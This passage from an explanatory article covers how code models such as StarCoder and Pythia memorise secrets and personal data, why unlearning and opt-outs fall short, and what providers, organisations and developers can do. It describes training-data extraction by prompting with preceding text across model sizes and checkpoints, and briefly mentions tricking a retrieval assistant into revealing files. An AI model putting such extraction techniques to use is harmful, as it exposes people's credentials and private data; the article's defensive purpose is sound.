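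Unlearning requires the developer to know which string to remove, so it can't address a leak that nobody has noticed. It is also hard to confirm that the removal worked. Longer prompts recovered some of the passages that StarCoder2-15B seemed to have lost during later fine-tuning, so a test with short prompts could similarly make unlearning look more thorough than it was.

A provider would also have to repeat the removal in every version it still offers, because an older model might still produce Mara's address. More and colleagues took 2,000 pieces of personal data from Pythia's training corpus and prompted the models with the text just before each one. The best single model produced 22% of them within 100 tokens. An attacker could have obtained 31% with access to several sizes of the model, or 33% with access to versions from several stages of its training.

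Opt-outs affect only models trained after the request. Before training StarCoder, BigCode removed the repositories of users who had opted out. A later request could keep the code out of StarCoder2 but couldn't change StarCoder's weights. Such an opt-out also covers only a user's own repositories, so a fork in someone else's account may stay in the corpus.

### What a provider can do

Unlike an outsider, a provider can compare its model's outputs with the training corpus. Before release, it can prompt the model with the exact text that precedes each secret its detectors found, then check whether the model reproduces the secret. If the provider turns off refusals and filters for this test, the results will show what the model has memorized, including secrets that the product currently hides.

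Secrets that the detectors missed are harder to deal with because the provider doesn't know where they are. It can estimate the risk by planting fake secrets in the corpus, some once and some many times, and then trying to extract them from the trained model. It can also report any real credentials it finds to the companies that issued them, which can then cancel them. Cancelling them would also protect their owners against other providers' models.

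### What an organisation that fine-tunes on its own code can do

When an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own code, each secret in that code is more likely to leak, because models memorise small datasets more readily, but the organisation also has a better chance of cleaning the data. It can export a list of current passwords and keys from its own systems and search the code for each one, which avoids most of the guesswork of a general detector. In the longer term, it can keep credentials in a separate store that programs read when they start, so that the code contains only a reference such as `DB_PASSWORD = read_secret("billing")`.

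Whether to add differential privacy depends on who will use the model. If customers can query it, the added privacy may be worth losing a few points of code quality. Differential privacy protects much less if the only users are programmers who can already read all of the code. The organisation could also leave its code out of training and let the assistant read the relevant files when someone asks a question. That avoids memorization, but an outsider could still try to trick the assistant into revealing what it reads.

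### What a developer who has published a key can do

A developer who has published a key should cancel it before doing anything else. Deleting the line from the file doesn't stop the key from working, and anyone who has copied the file still has it. The developer should then check the service's logs for any use of the key since it became public.

After that, the developer can remove the key from the current file and the repository's history, and ask the owners of any forks to do the same. This makes future models less likely to train on the file, which matters most if the file also contains personal data.

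Asking a chatbot to complete the key is a poor way to find out whether a model has memorized it. A failed attempt proves little, because the model may refuse to give a key it has memorized or may produce it only once in twenty attempts. If the developer pastes in part of the key or the code around it, the provider may also keep the conversation and use it to train a later model.
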